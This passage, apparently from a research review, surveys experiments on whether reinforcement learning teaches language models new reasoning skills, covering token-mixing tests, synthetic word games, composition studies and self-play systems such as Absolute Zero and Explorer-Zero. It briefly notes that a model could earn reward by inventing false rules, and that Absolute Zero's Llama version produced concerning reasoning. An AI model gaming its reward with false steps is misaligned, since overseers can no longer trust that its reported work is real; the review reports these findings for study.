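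The first test was *power sampling*, which favours responses that are already likely under the base model. It raises the probability of every complete response to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible responses to calculate this directly, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of a response and tends to keep changes that make the whole more probable. If RL only made the base model's likely responses more likely, power sampling should have recovered much of the gain.

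On AIME, power sampling recovered none of the gain beyond what the base model achieved by always picking its most likely next token. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered 18% of the gain for this model and up to 27% for two others. The failure on AIME may be partly due to the method rather than the idea. Power sampling raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and 22.4% of its responses never reached a final answer.

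In the second test, Zhang and colleagues combined the two models. At each position, they compared the models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. If these differed, the program used the RL-trained model's choice. Otherwise, it sampled a token from the base model as usual. The RL-trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the RL-trained model's gain. With only 120 problems, the true share could plausibly be from 77% to 109%.

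The first borrowed token in all 1,920 responses was "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself. This raised pass@1 to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it presumably elicits a more careful kind of writing that the base model had already learned.

Most of the gain came later in the response, where the other borrowed tokens added 5.2 points after the same opening. Some of this gain might have come from using a most likely token instead of a random sample, so the researchers also tried the base model's own most likely token wherever the models disagreed. That added only 1.5 points.

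### Why a few tokens can matter

A model that differs from its base model at only 4% of positions can still have learned a lot. The combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained around 250 choices borrowed from the reward-trained model. Each choice also became part of the text that the base model continued from. The combined responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, although the base model wrote 96% of their tokens.

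One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two simpler ones, with 51 and 67 solutions. The base model could find both sets, but it never gave the right answer in 16 attempts. When a response written by both models reached a total of 118, the base model's most likely next token was the start of a new heading, while the RL-trained model's was "Wait". The response continued with "Wait", and the base model did most of the remaining work. It checked whether the sets overlapped, found that both included (0, 0), and answered 117.

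The skill here is stopping at the right moment, which is hard to reduce to a rule. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at positions where the RL-trained model often did, pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under another rule, they inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the RL-trained model used the word nearly six times per response.

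A simple classifier could often find the positions where RL had changed the model's predictions most, using little more than the base model's uncertainty. But applying power sampling only at those positions brought no improvement.

The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned. A chess coach who overrules a student on two moves out of forty changes 5% of the game, but choosing those two moves may take years of study. The 4% could also overstate the change, since many of the borrowed tokens only altered the wording, such as replacing "perhaps" with "maybe". Zhang and colleagues did not test which borrowed tokens mattered.

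The base model also has to be able to use the help. On a problem about a rhombus drawn on a curve, the borrowed "Wait" led the combined response to question a wrong assumption, but the response then kept the assumption and gave the wrong answer. Someone with every document used to train Qwen3 might find where it had learned to check for overlapping solutions, but not how often it would do so.

With 256 attempts per problem, the combined model also did well, solving 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Randomly choosing one of the two models for each whole response, in a proportion that matched the combined model's pass@1, solved only 61.5%. What the RL-trained model had learned was therefore more useful than its own pass@256 suggested, because using its choices one at a time kept more of the base model's variety.

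Zhang and colleagues do not claim that RL created solutions the base model could never have produced. The combination of the two models has a statistically significant lead over the RL-trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. It also runs both models for every token, so 256 of its attempts take far more compute than 256 from either model alone.

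## Experiments in which everything the model had read is known

Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 learned from trillions of tokens of text that outsiders cannot search. When one of these models uses an unfamiliar method after RL, outsiders can't rule out that it read about the method during pretraining. Repeated sampling doesn't settle this either, because a method that never appears in the samples may be very rare rather than absent.

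Some researchers therefore write a program that generates the training text from a short list of rules. They then know exactly what the model has read, and they can change the text to see what difference it makes. They can also check every step of the model's work automatically, instead of only its final answer. But the tasks are artificial and the models are small. Two of the studies below trained models from scratch on such text. The others started with an ordinary web-trained model and taught it tasks with invented names or rules, which gives less control over what it already knew.

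### A word game with known rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small language model on a game played with strings of letters. Each of 20 letters has one to three possible expansions. For example, c can expand into "ae", and a into "bc". No two letters share an expansion, so a player can also contract "ae" back into c without ambiguity. The string "bae" therefore contracts to "bc", and then to a.

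The pretraining text consisted of random sequences of 5 to 50 moves, with no goal. Each move applied one rule, and each line gave the string before the move, the move and the string after it.

During RL, the model received a long string that a program had grown from one letter, and had to contract it back to that letter within 256 tokens. The model had to write out every move, so the token limit also limited the number of moves. In the easiest group of problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time fit within the limit. In the next group, the shortest such solution was one move too long, and in the hardest group it was four moves too long. RL used only problems from the three easiest groups.

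The base model solved 14 of 80 test problems, or 17.5%, when it had 1,024 attempts at each.

| Group | Moves over the limit | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 of 16 |

After RL, the model could solve problems from the two hardest groups within 16 attempts.

The token limit explains part of this contrast. A model that applies one rule at a time cannot finish the harder problems in 256 tokens, no matter how many attempts it gets, though it might finish some with a higher limit. RL therefore taught the model a shorter way to get answers that it could, in principle, already reach. The base model must have skipped at least one step in each of its four successes in groups 2 and 3, so it already skipped steps occasionally, whether validly or not.

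### Valid shortcuts and false ones

The reward depended only on the format of the moves and the final letter, so a model could earn it by making up a rule that turned an awkward string directly into the target. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the real rules, they could check every contraction the model wrote.

Some contractions combined two or more rules in sequence. For example, the model might contract "bae" directly to "a". No line of the training text did this, but it follows from the rules that contract "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". Other contractions applied separate rules to neighbouring parts of a string at the same time. Any remaining contraction that was not itself a rule was false.

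Valid shortcuts appeared late. Early in RL, the model's successful solutions mostly applied one rule at a time, and RL made the model better at that. Sequential shortcuts began to increase at around 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule contractions by about 12,500. Simultaneous shortcuts came later still. The model found new sequential shortcuts fastest at around 10,000 iterations, but by the end of training it mostly reused ones from earlier in training.

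### What RL learns from failed attempts

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, with the same prompts, final-answer check and number of attempts per prompt. This model improved faster at first but soon levelled off. The RL-trained model kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

Rejection fine-tuning produced a model that tried many shortcuts, but most of them were false, so a lack of experimenting does not explain the method's failure. The RL-trained model used more valid shortcuts and far fewer false ones.

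A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that n of the G rollouts for a prompt succeed, and that a particular move appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up GRPO's advantages for the rollouts that contain the move gives

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The first factor is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures. GRPO therefore makes a move more likely if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and less likely if it appears in a smaller share. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures, so it can use only k⁺/n.

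Each group in this experiment had four rollouts. Suppose two succeed, and a false move appears in one of the successes and in both failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on both successful solutions, including the false move. Under GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the advantages of the three rollouts containing the false move add up to 1 − 2 = −1, and the move becomes less likely.

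The calculation leaves out clipping and GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, so it gives only the direction of the effect. The two methods are also closer in theory than this example suggests, because with unlimited rollouts and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the model in the same direction as RL. They differ in practice because rejection fine-tuning repeatedly trains the model to copy a small number of accepted solutions, including any mistakes in them.

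### The order of moves in the pretraining text

Whether shortcuts appeared depended on the pretraining text. Abdulsalam and colleagues used a weight to control how strongly the text favoured contractions over expansions. For instance, if a string allowed three expansions and one contraction, the program chose the contraction 25% of the time at a weight of 1 and 57% of the time at a weight of 4. A higher weight produced more contractions and longer runs of them.

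RL never reliably produced shortcuts at low weights, but they appeared earlier and more often as the weight increased. To find out whether the number of contractions or their order mattered, the researchers generated another text with about as many contractions as the text with a weight of 2, but with fewer of them in a row. A model pretrained on this text developed few shortcuts, much like the model pretrained on the text with a weight of 1.

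The runs of contractions seem to have given RL something to compress. No line in the text showed a shortcut, but a model that had often seen one contraction follow another was better prepared to merge them. A count of the contractions in each text would not have shown this difference.

### The same effect in a web-trained model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using logic circuits instead of strings. The model had to simplify each circuit, which was a list of operations such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The researchers replaced the operations' names with meaningless tokens, taught the model how to eliminate them one at a time, and then trained it with GRPO and a limit of 128 tokens.

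Before RL, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that were short enough to work through one step at a time within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits in the four harder groups within 16 attempts. Each of those solutions used at least one valid shortcut, and none relied on a false step.

The variable names changed with every circuit, so memorising particular strings would not have helped. The researchers looked at four shortcuts that nobody had demonstrated to the model.

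| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In each of the first three shortcuts, the part in brackets is always true or always false, so it can be dropped. The model applied the same idea to the third, which it had never needed in training. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it.

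Qwen3's pretraining text almost certainly covered this kind of logic, and the model may have recognised it even though the operations were disguised. However, the model never used the fourth shortcut, a standard textbook law, in 11 opportunities. If it had simply been recalling textbook logic, it would probably have used that law at least once.

### Combining skills the model already has

A shortcut merges steps that the model can already take. In composition, which is more general, the model uses the result of one skill as the starting point for another. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied composition with 25 small functions that change a string of text, each with a meaningless name. For example, func_16 removes repeated letters and func_15 puts brackets around each letter, so func_15(func_16("aab")) first gives "ab" and then «a»«b».

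In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote worked solutions while it could see the functions' definitions. The researchers deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each name did. In the second stage, the model saw only the names. It practised with some of the functions, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others.

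| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on problems with two nested functions, sometimes mixed with single-function problems, also raised accuracy on problems with four nested functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised with more than two.

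A model that has only become more reliable at individual skills can look as though it has learned to combine them. Wang and colleagues tested this effect by training models only on single operations in four invented algebraic systems. The models' success rates on problems with two to five operations correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

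That explanation doesn't fit the string functions. After RL on single functions, Llama got about 90% of single-function problems right. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 81% of pairs (0.9²) and 73% of triples (0.9³). Longer intermediate strings would make the later steps more difficult, but hardly enough to explain why it solved almost no triples.

The model's mistakes also suggest that it had trouble combining the functions. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the mistakes. The most common one was ignoring the nesting, for example by working out only one of the functions. RL on pairs eliminated this error, and most of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

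More attempts widened the gap on difficult problems. With five nested functions, a model trained with RL on both single functions and pairs led the first-stage model by about 4 points on the first attempt and about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. On one or two functions, the first-stage model caught up with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found with their base models. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier tests used too many problems that the base model could already solve, so models could earn rewards with little need to learn anything else.

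Some of what the model had learned carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL on strings alone, a model that already knew the basics of Countdown solved 35% of puzzles with three numbers, up from about 17%. RL on single string functions raised the share only to about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had not practiced Countdown failed completely.

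Abdulsalam and colleagues object that an experiment with a web-trained model cannot show whether the ability to combine skills is new or already existed in weaker form after pretraining. Llama's pretraining data certainly included a lot of computer code, where one function often takes another's result as its input. The experiment shows more clearly that RL on pairs worked where rejection fine-tuning on pairs did not.

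### Practising the parts and practising the whole

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar result on common data structures, such as lists and search trees. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert a 4 at a certain position in the list [1, 2, 3]. A combined problem might ask it to insert the 4, then delete the first number, then insert a 5.

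RL on single steps often improved accuracy on those steps but helped little on combined problems. RL on combined problems improved both. The two kinds of training differed most on problems where the model had to work through separate branches and then merge their results. On these problems, all the models were nearly perfect at single steps, but the accuracy of the model trained only on single steps fell to almost zero on larger combined problems.

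He and colleagues suggest two reasons. An early mistake spoils every later step, and a model that always starts from a fresh list gets no practice with the lists its own earlier steps produce.

They also fine-tuned a model on correct step-by-step solutions that a program had written. This model did well on problems of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, where the RL-trained model did better.

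### Learning that starts without a single success

RL on pairs worked partly because the string model could already solve some pairs. Learning is harder on problems where every rollout fails, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems for studying such cases.

One group of problems came from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language to describe the factories and wrote new puzzles. In one family, called HAS, the factory had to accept every robot whose tape contained a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, a version of Qwen3-4B, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts.

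Ordinary RL, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while fully correct programs remained extremely rare. They went back to rewarding only complete success, and for about 450 more steps the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

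Sun and colleagues call this sudden rise *grokking*, which means abruptly mastering a task after a long period with little visible progress. Partial credit mattered because it made complete solutions just common enough for the model to find. Each training step produced 768 programs, so if one program in 10,000 were correct, the model would write a correct one about every 13 steps, even though all 128 attempts at a single puzzle would almost always fail.

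Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but this depended on the choice of puzzles. The researchers first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two families of about equal difficulty. The model went on to master HAS after practising a family that involved recognising patterns in the tape, but had a low success rate on HAS after practising one that treated the colours as the digits of a number. In a harder family called PREPEND, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with partial credit.

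Sun and colleagues argue that Manufactoria was new to the model because no text in their invented language existed before. The ideas behind it were probably less new. The researchers compare the factories to finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, and checking whether a sequence contains a pattern is a common exercise for such machines. The experiment shows that RL can teach a model to solve a problem it had failed 128 times, but it doesn't show that the model invented the method without help from pretraining.

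Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills spread, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on separate features, such as gravity or a moving box, the model solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined them, up from almost none. This seems to contradict He and colleagues, who found that practice on parts rarely carried over to combinations. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can often put two working pieces side by side. The model still solved almost none of the special cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball whose path repeats exactly.

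### What pretraining has to supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that each took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL to problems of different lengths and counted a solution only if the answer and all the steps were correct.

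On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, RL improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. This practice also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard brought no comparable gain.

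Zhang and colleagues conclude that the studies that disagree about whether RL teaches new abilities tested different levels of difficulty. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble what a base model has already practised, so RL mainly makes the model more reliable on them. Artificial tasks leave more to learn, if the model can solve some of the practice problems.

A second experiment kept the arithmetic the same but changed the subject of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. The pretraining text covered one subject thoroughly but included only two-operation problems on the other. When the second subject made up 0.1% of the text or less, RL did not teach the model to handle it. At 1%, RL extended the model's ability on that subject to problems with up to 20 operations.

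Even 1% of a 10-billion-token text is 100 million tokens, which is a lot of practice. A list of topics without proportions would be the same for the model with 0.1% and the model with 1%, but only the model with 1% was ready to learn from rewards.

Further pretraining just before RL could also help. With the same total computing power, models further pretrained on problems with 11 to 14 operations and then trained with RL scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than models trained with RL alone.

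### Choosing between taught strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked for new reasoning patterns in a controlled task and found none. They used arithmetic that wraps around at 11, like hours on an 11-hour clock, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number, and in others it had to work back from the result to the starting number.

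The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations. One version of the model learned to work forwards from the start, which suits the first kind of problem, and another learned to work backwards from the end, which suits the second. The third version's training solutions used one of the two strategies, chosen at random for each problem. The researchers then trained all three versions with RL on problems with six to nine operations.

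| Strategies taught | Finding the result, before → after RL | Finding the start, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 steps to choose the better one for each problem. It then became more accurate at using the chosen strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call these two processes *strategy selection* and *strategy improvement*. The models that knew only one strategy improved at it but never developed the other, even though they kept failing on half of the problems.

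The models needed harder practice problems to improve. When RL used problems of the same length as the worked solutions, the two models with a single strategy became slightly worse at longer problems. The model with both strategies still learned to choose between them.

Selection may also explain why some habits become more common during RL. When 90% of the practice problems asked for the result, the model worked forwards about 90% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that self-correction in models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have become more common in the same way, because it suited the problems the models practised on.

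Their test of composition fit this pattern. They joined several short problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and applied RL to chains of three to five problems. RL substantially improved the model's performance on longer chains if the worked solutions had included some chains of two. Without those examples, RL did not improve performance, although the model could already solve the separate problems.

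Krishnamurthy and colleagues got similar results when the arithmetic wrapped around at 13, and changing the training settings did not clearly improve them. But the experiment used one small model and one kind of task, so it does not show that RL can never produce a new pattern. The researchers do not claim that it does, and they acknowledge that longer RL on harder problems appears to have produced new patterns elsewhere.

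### How far the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from different tests of what is new.

| Study | What would count as new | Length of RL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | A valid shortcut absent from the training text | Over 12,500 iterations | Found |
| Yuan and colleagues | Solving previously unsolvable problems by combining skills | About 600 steps | Found |
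| Sun and colleagues | Solving a family of problems after 128 failures on each | Several hundred steps | Found for HAS, not for PREPEND |
| Zhang and colleagues | Higher pass@128 than the base model | 200,000 practice samples | Found for problems beyond the pretraining range |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | A reasoning pattern absent from the worked solutions | 500 to 1,000 steps | Not found |

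If a model learns from chains of two and then solves chains of five, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this an improvement in an existing strategy. It might count as a new skill under a definition based on what the model could solve before. The string-function result can also be described either way, because Llama had seen nested functions in code. The shortcuts in the word game are harder to describe as only an improvement, since every move in the pretraining text applied exactly one rule.

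The tasks also rewarded change in different ways. In the word game, the token limit made the taught method useless on longer problems, but skipping a single move was enough to solve some of them. The model could then learn to skip two. The model that knew only how to work forwards would also have earned more reward by changing its method, but it may not have been able to do so gradually. Working backwards differs from working forwards starting with the first line, and a partial version of it would seldom give the right answer.

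The model's rewards were probably misleading as well. With only 11 possible answers, a random guess is right about 9% of the time, and the model found the starting number in only about 11% of its attempts. Most of its rewards on those problems may therefore have been for lucky guesses.

Longer training could explain why the word game produced new patterns and the clock arithmetic did not. Shortcuts became common in the word game only after about 5,000 iterations, at least five times as long as any of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' runs. But the models and batches differed so much that the number of steps is a poor measure of how much each model had learned.

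The results on composition may conflict because the two models started with problems of different difficulty. The string model practised on pairs of functions, some of which it could already solve. The arithmetic model without example chains went straight to chains of three to five, which may have been too hard for it to learn from. Training length does not explain the conflict, because the string model learned to combine functions within about 600 steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not report trying RL on chains of two without the worked examples. That experiment would help to show whether composition needs examples or only an easier first step.

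## Absolute Zero and later systems that write their own training problems

RL works best on problems that a model can sometimes solve. As the model improves, these problems become too easy, and somebody has to write harder ones. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes them itself. During training, the same language model alternates between writing small programming tasks as the *proposer* and attempting them as the *solver*. A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, checks its work in both roles.

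### Three tasks from one program

Every task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the digits of a number and multiplies the total by how many digits there are. Given 352, the program returns (3 + 5 + 2) × 3 = 30.

In a *deduction* task, the solver gets the program and the input 352 and must predict the output. In an *abduction* task, it gets the program and the output 30 and must find an input that produces it. One answer is 352, but 78 also works, since (7 + 8) × 2 is 30. The interpreter therefore runs the program on the solver's input and checks that the output is 30. In an *induction* task, the solver gets several input-output pairs and a short description and must write the program. The interpreter tests this program on other pairs, so a program that only lists the given pairs will fail.

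For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and the interpreter computes the output. The reference answer is therefore correct even when the model could not have worked it out. The interpreter also rejects programs that crash or that give different outputs on two runs.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The base model wrote an initial set of tasks before training. After that, each prompt to the proposer included a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

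To score a deduction or abduction task, the solver attempts it several times. If r is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once, 0.5 for one it gets right four times, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for tasks the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. Unsolved tasks must earn nothing, because the proposer could otherwise get the maximum reward by writing impossible ones, such as asking for the input to a program that scrambles it irreversibly.

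### Results in programming and mathematics

The best 7-billion-parameter version started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a base model that Alibaba specialised for programming. The table compares it with models that other researchers trained by RL on problems that the models did not write themselves. Not all of them started from the same version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Practice problems supplied | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
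|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | – | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3% | 33.5% | 47.4% |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2% | 45.8% | 41.5% |

Absolute Zero had the highest average of the models compared, partly because specialized models had their averages pulled down by their weaker subject. PRIME-Zero was much better at mathematics but lost nearly 20 points in programming. In programming, Absolute Zero led CodeR1-12k by only 0.3 points.

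The rise in mathematics is more surprising, because the model had practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues report that six models trained on curated programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics, compared with 15.2 for Absolute Zero. However, four of the six started from Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which already scored 37.0%, so they had less to gain. The other two started from the same coder model as Absolute Zero and gained about 4 points. Absolute Zero's final score was about 2 points above that of the instruction-tuned version, so much of its gain may have come from making existing mathematical ability usable.

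This result is relevant to Ord's guess that RL does little to broaden a model's abilities beyond the tasks developers train it on. Practice on code did improve the model's mathematics, but the base model's pretraining had already covered mathematics.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" in Absolute Zero means only that people supplied no practice problems for reinforcement learning. The base model had been trained on a large part of the web and had learned Python before it proposed its first task. People did supply the interpreter, the three task types and the instructions for each.

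The gains depended heavily on the base model. Average scores rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for Qwen coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, to 19.2%, slightly less than it gained from RL on existing mathematics problems. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter coder model was 3.6 points behind the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics. After both trained with Absolute Zero, it was 0.7 points ahead. The extra code in its pretraining apparently helped it learn from tasks about code.

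Some behaviors became common without any direct reward. On abduction tasks, responses grew longer as the model tried one input after another until the output matched. On induction tasks, it often wrote a plan in comments between lines of code. Human programmers also write such comments, so the base model had probably seen many examples. The Llama version occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning, and they call for safety training in future systems.

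### Majority votes and saved states

An interpreter can check only tasks that can be run as code. *OPT-Zero*, described in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), instead uses optimisation software to check problems that ask for the best value under given constraints. Other systems have had to find a substitute for an exact check.

In R-Zero (2025), one model writes problems, a second model answers each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This majority vote works if the second model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, a large vote will pick the right answer. If it is right 30% of the time but makes the same mistake 40% of the time, the vote will pick the mistake, and training will make that mistake more common.

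Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested R-Zero on Qwen3-8B-Base in *G-Zero*. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 7.2% to 13.3%, but its score on a strict test of following instructions fell from 43.1% to 37.6%. Three of these researchers had also worked on R-Zero.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) presents a more reliable check for tasks with many steps. The proposer carries out a task before setting it. In a simulated household, for instance, it might find an apple, pick it up and put it in the fridge, then describe the task in words. The system saves the state of the household at the end and after each step that the proposer marks as a subtask. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the description. A program then compares the changes the solver made with those recorded in the saved states.

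This guarantees that the task is possible, since the proposer has just done it. It also allows partial credit. A solver that reaches the final state scores 1, and one that fails scores the fraction of subtask states it reached.

The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and AppWorld (a set of simulated apps). They compared it with Self-Challenging and an adapted version of R-Zero. In Self-Challenging, a fixed model writes both the tasks and the programs that check them. The adapted R-Zero counted the most common final state as correct.

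| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 7% | 25% |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24% | 25% | 47% |
| Self-Challenging | 66% | 36% | 52% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85% | 43% | 60% |
| RL on human-written tasks | 96% | 50% | 63% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 99% | 63% | 69% |

The AppWorld figures are for a model with 30 billion parameters, and the others are for a model with 4 billion. Training on human-written tasks alone worked better than training on self-written tasks alone, but the results were close in AppWorld, where the original developers had spent five months producing the data. The combination in the last row did best, but it added 200 steps of self-play to the RL on human-written tasks, and this extra training may explain part of its lead.

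Training worked much better when the proposer had carried out its tasks in the environment. When the proposer wrote tasks from a description of the environment, and a majority vote supplied the reference state, the trained model solved 4.8% of ScienceWorld tasks, fewer than the untrained model. When the proposer had carried out the tasks, but there was no partial credit, the trained model solved 24.7%. Adding subtasks raised this to 42.9%, although this changed both the tasks and the rewards.

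Saved states can still be a poor check if the description is vague, because a solver that follows it in a different but reasonable way may end in a state that does not match the saved one.

### Learning from hints

G-Zero does not check whether answers are correct, so it can train on requests for advice or a short story. One model, the proposer, writes a request and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. Training makes the hinted answer more likely and the unhinted one less likely, so the generator learns to answer as if it had the hint.

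The proposer earns a reward for hints that change the generator's view of its own first answer. If that answer has T tokens, the reward is, before penalties for long hints and repetitive requests,

δ = (1/T) Σ [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request, hint)],

where each probability also depends on the tokens before it. If the hint halves the probability of a typical token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. An easy request gives a δ near zero because the generator already answers well, and so does a useless hint.

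But a misleading hint can also make the first answer look unlikely, so δ doesn't measure whether the second answer is better. Huang and colleagues prove that their method can approach the best possible generator, assuming that the hinted answers are better most of the time. In practice, they discard the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because those hints may give the answer away.

The gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8% to 43.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's score on AIME 2025 rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, although mathematics made up less than a tenth of its first-round training pairs. The hints therefore probably brought out ability the base model already had.

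### Pretraining without any documents

All of these systems start from a model trained on web text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts from random weights instead. A *generator* writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a computer runs them. A *learner* then trains to predict each byte (a number from 0 to 255) of the output from the bytes before it, just as a base model learns to predict the next token of a document. The language can in principle express any computation. Every string of its instructions runs, so even a random generator produces programs that run.

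Most random programs are useless for training. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward by printing random bytes. Their final reward compares the direction in which training on the new output would push the learner's weights with the direction in which those weights have moved over the second half of training so far. The reward is higher when the push is stronger and the two directions lie closer to the same line. An output the learner has mastered produces almost no push, and random bytes push in unrelated directions. The researchers chose this formula after trying several at small scale.

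By round 256, the generator had written programs that print the powers of 3, and by round 512, programs that print the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …). Random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find either.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real text, code, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its prediction error fell steadily as they spent more computing power on self-play, following

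L = E + A × C^(−α),

where L is the error, C is the computing power, and E is a floor that the error approaches but never crosses. On web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computing power removed about 25% of the error above the floor. Published values of α for models trained directly on text are 0.048 to 0.099.

This does not mean that self-play teaches a model to predict text faster than training on text does. Without natural data, the lowest loss the model can reach on text is higher, because the generator's programs won't contain the spelling of English words or the names of cities, except by chance. The researchers distinguish such *contingent* information from structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, and claim only that self-play can supply the shared structure.

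The learner could also pick up simple tasks from examples in its input, with no further training. Given enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up paired items with nearly 100% accuracy. When adding two numbers, it got the lower four binary digits correct after about four examples and the upper four after about eight. Models trained on random programs could do little of this.

This is fairly strong evidence that transferable skills can arise without documents, because the weights started random and no natural data updated them. The researchers did use real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, which provided a little outside guidance. The result is weak so far as a way to build useful models. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and training on sequences from hand-designed grammars worked better for text and code.

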